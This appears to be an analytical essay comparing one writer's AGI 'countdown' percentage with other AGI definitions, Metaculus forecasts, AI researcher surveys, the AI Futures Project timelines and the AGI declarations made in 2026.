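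Two earlier surveys do not fit Thompson's claim that AGI has always meant median ability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked about machines that could do all or almost all the tasks people can. Thompson could answer that neither survey used the term AGI.

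Thompson would have more trouble with a question on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. The question, posted in January 2020, asks about "weakly general" AI (Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*) and requires, among other things, a mathematics score at the 75th percentile of students. Nearly any adult can pass the coffee test, however, so Thompson could fairly have written that AGI has often meant ordinary human ability.

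His second objection, that CHC theory is controversial, is correct. He quotes a 2019 call for the "annulment" of the "unhappy marriage" behind it, and Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 authors, who has called *g* a statistical artifact. Many psychologists believe that *g*, a single general factor, underlies all mental tests, but the rival score adds up ten separate abilities and does not depend on *g*. Hendrycks and colleagues also refer readers to two 2019 discussions of the theory's strengths and limits.

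Thompson used children's IQ tests to defend the embodiment requirement. Hendrycks and colleagues say almost all major intelligence tests of this kind now follow CHC designs, explicitly or implicitly.

Other critics have found more serious problems with the method. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would still earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as an open question whether a test adapted from one for people measures the same ability in a machine. The same doubt applies to Thompson's checklist, which includes IQ and SAT scores. Thompson has never published any weights, so his weighting is harder to criticise than an equal one.

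The third objection concerns physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out on purpose because they wanted to test how well a system thinks, not how well it moves or feels. Thompson replied that an intelligence unable to interact physically with the world is not general. That is reasonable, but it cannot explain why their score is lower than his. GPT-5 had no body, so adding physical tests would have reduced its score, from 57% to about 46% if they made up a fifth of the total. Thompson's stricter definition should have given the lower number, but his was 31 points higher.

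Finally, Thompson said the authors were biased and singled out "a long-time AI critic from NYU", evidently Gary Marcus, the only author from New York University. Even if Marcus wanted a low score, Thompson would still need to show which results were wrong, and he doesn't name any.

The group was also less uniform than he implies. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw AI's success with unsolved mathematics problems. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

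### What the crowd expects

Forecasters usually give a date for AGI, which readers cannot compare directly with Thompson's percentage because the percentage does not show how long the remaining progress will take. A crowd that expects AGI in 2030 could accept his score and think the remaining progress will be slow. Someone who thought machines were only halfway there could still expect AGI within two years if they expected progress to speed up.

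In November 2026, the Metaculus forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. A few months earlier, it was 8 November 2030, and the forecast for the easier question about "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027. In October 2025, the two forecasts were June 2033 and 17 October 2027. The forecast for general AI moved about three years earlier in little more than a year, while the one for weakly general AI hardly moved.

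Both questions have criteria, fixed in advance, for settling them. For weakly general AI, a single system must converse well enough to win a silver prize in an old Turing-test contest, in which judges try to tell machines from people. It must also reach the required SAT mathematics score and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria for general AI are harder to meet. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, specifies a "single unified software system" that can pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, solve programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car.

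Critics argue that these criteria are too easy to represent AGI. A developer could train an existing model on exam questions and the Atari game until it passed both, and it might still be poor at learning anything else. Even a system that met the harder list might not be able to replace a typical office worker. If so, the crowd is forecasting when a machine will pass certain tests, which could happen before AGI arrives. AGI could also arrive earlier than the forecast if its definition doesn't require physical skills, because an AI might master all intellectual work and still fail to build the car.

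The Metaculus question includes assembling a model car, which makes it unusually relevant to Thompson, whose last 1% depends on a robot assembling furniture. In October 2026, Thompson wrote that the final point rested on "a single demonstration" of such assembly, "which looks imminent", a looser standard than the average human reliability he had required in September. The crowd's forecast date is more than three years away, but the question also requires the system to pass other tests, and a scale model is probably more delicate work than a shoe rack, so a robot could complete Thompson's countdown in 2027 without proving the forecast wrong.

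### What the experts expect

Surveys of AI researchers give later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Responses to the same question a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

When asked about occupations, the researchers put the 50% date for the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for tasks. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The 2017 survey had a similar gap. Respondents may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation", and the size of the gap is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise estimate.

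*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, describes a more recent survey that was no less cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2026, and its panel of experts and proven forecasters gave a median date of 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining AGI.

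The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

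Lifland and colleagues took their main evidence from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

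This group has usually used "AGI" to mean something close to Thompson's ASI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) uses the term for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group therefore gives roughly even odds of expert-level AI before 2028, while Thompson was still waiting for a robot to match the average person's manual dexterity.

| Source | What counts | Physical skill required? | Score or date |
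|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | The average human | Yes | 99% in November 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | No | 57% for GPT-5 |
| Metaculus | A list of tests, including building a model car | Yes | April 2030 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 50% by 2047 |
| Expert panel described by Lee | Top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work | No | Median of 2050 |
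| Lifland and colleagues | Top experts at virtually all tasks | No | 35–65% before 2028 |

### Whether Thompson was right to distrust them

Thompson thinks crowds and experts underestimate exponential growth. In January 2024, DeepMind's AlphaGeometry did nearly as well on geometry problems as an average Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. At the time, Metaculus forecasters expected an open-source AI to win gold in January 2028. Thompson wrote that crowd estimates about exponential growth "may be becoming irrelevant".

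He was right about the direction. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That was two and a half years before the crowd's date. Gemini was not open-source, so the result did not meet the Metaculus question's condition, but it showed that AI could already do the mathematics.

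Thompson was also right that Terence Tao had underestimated AI's chances at that Olympiad. His earlier complaint about Tao now seems weaker. In June 2023, Tao predicted that the AI of 2026 would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. When a DeepMind system found new mathematical results that December, Thompson took this to mean that AI had reached that level years early, but one discovery does not show that a system is a reliable co-author. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tao's date therefore seems accurate, though his description was perhaps too modest.

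The wider record supports Thompson more strongly than either of his examples. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes was about 2054, 28 years too late. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

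These errors do not show that AGI is close in Thompson's sense, because most of them concern mathematics, software and AI companies' revenue, while his missing 1% is about robots' hands. Forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by then. Some predictions much bolder than those of cautious experts have failed too. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent forecasts and counted only the Olympiad gold as a hit. One of the misses was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a small and unusual sample.

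Metaculus forecasters have moved their date for general AI earlier, toward Thompson's view. In October 2023, he predicted AGI "much sooner" than 2028, and he may still prove closer to the actual date than they were.

### The declarations of 2026

In 2026, some people stopped forecasting AGI and announced that it had already arrived. Mark Gubrud did so on 23 March. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang did so the next day, before GPT-6 Astra's release, and again in September. After Astra's release, OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there".

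The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra had no direct result on many of the proposed ones. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed one of them, a list of ten very different tasks, and would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang.

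ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, gave the most relevant result for Thompson's median standard. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This supports Thompson's view that machines had caught up with the average person mentally, although the organisation behind the test warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra was weaker on some tests of practical computer work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

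The AGI Society also separated Astra's abilities from those of AI as a whole. A stronger internal OpenAI model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra had helped to check it, so the discovery was not evidence of Astra's own ability. Metaculus makes a similar distinction by requiring a single system, but Thompson does not. When he raised the countdown to 99% for a household robot in September 2026, he wrote that "demonstrated capability across systems is sufficient". His score can therefore reach 100% before any one machine has all the abilities of his median human.
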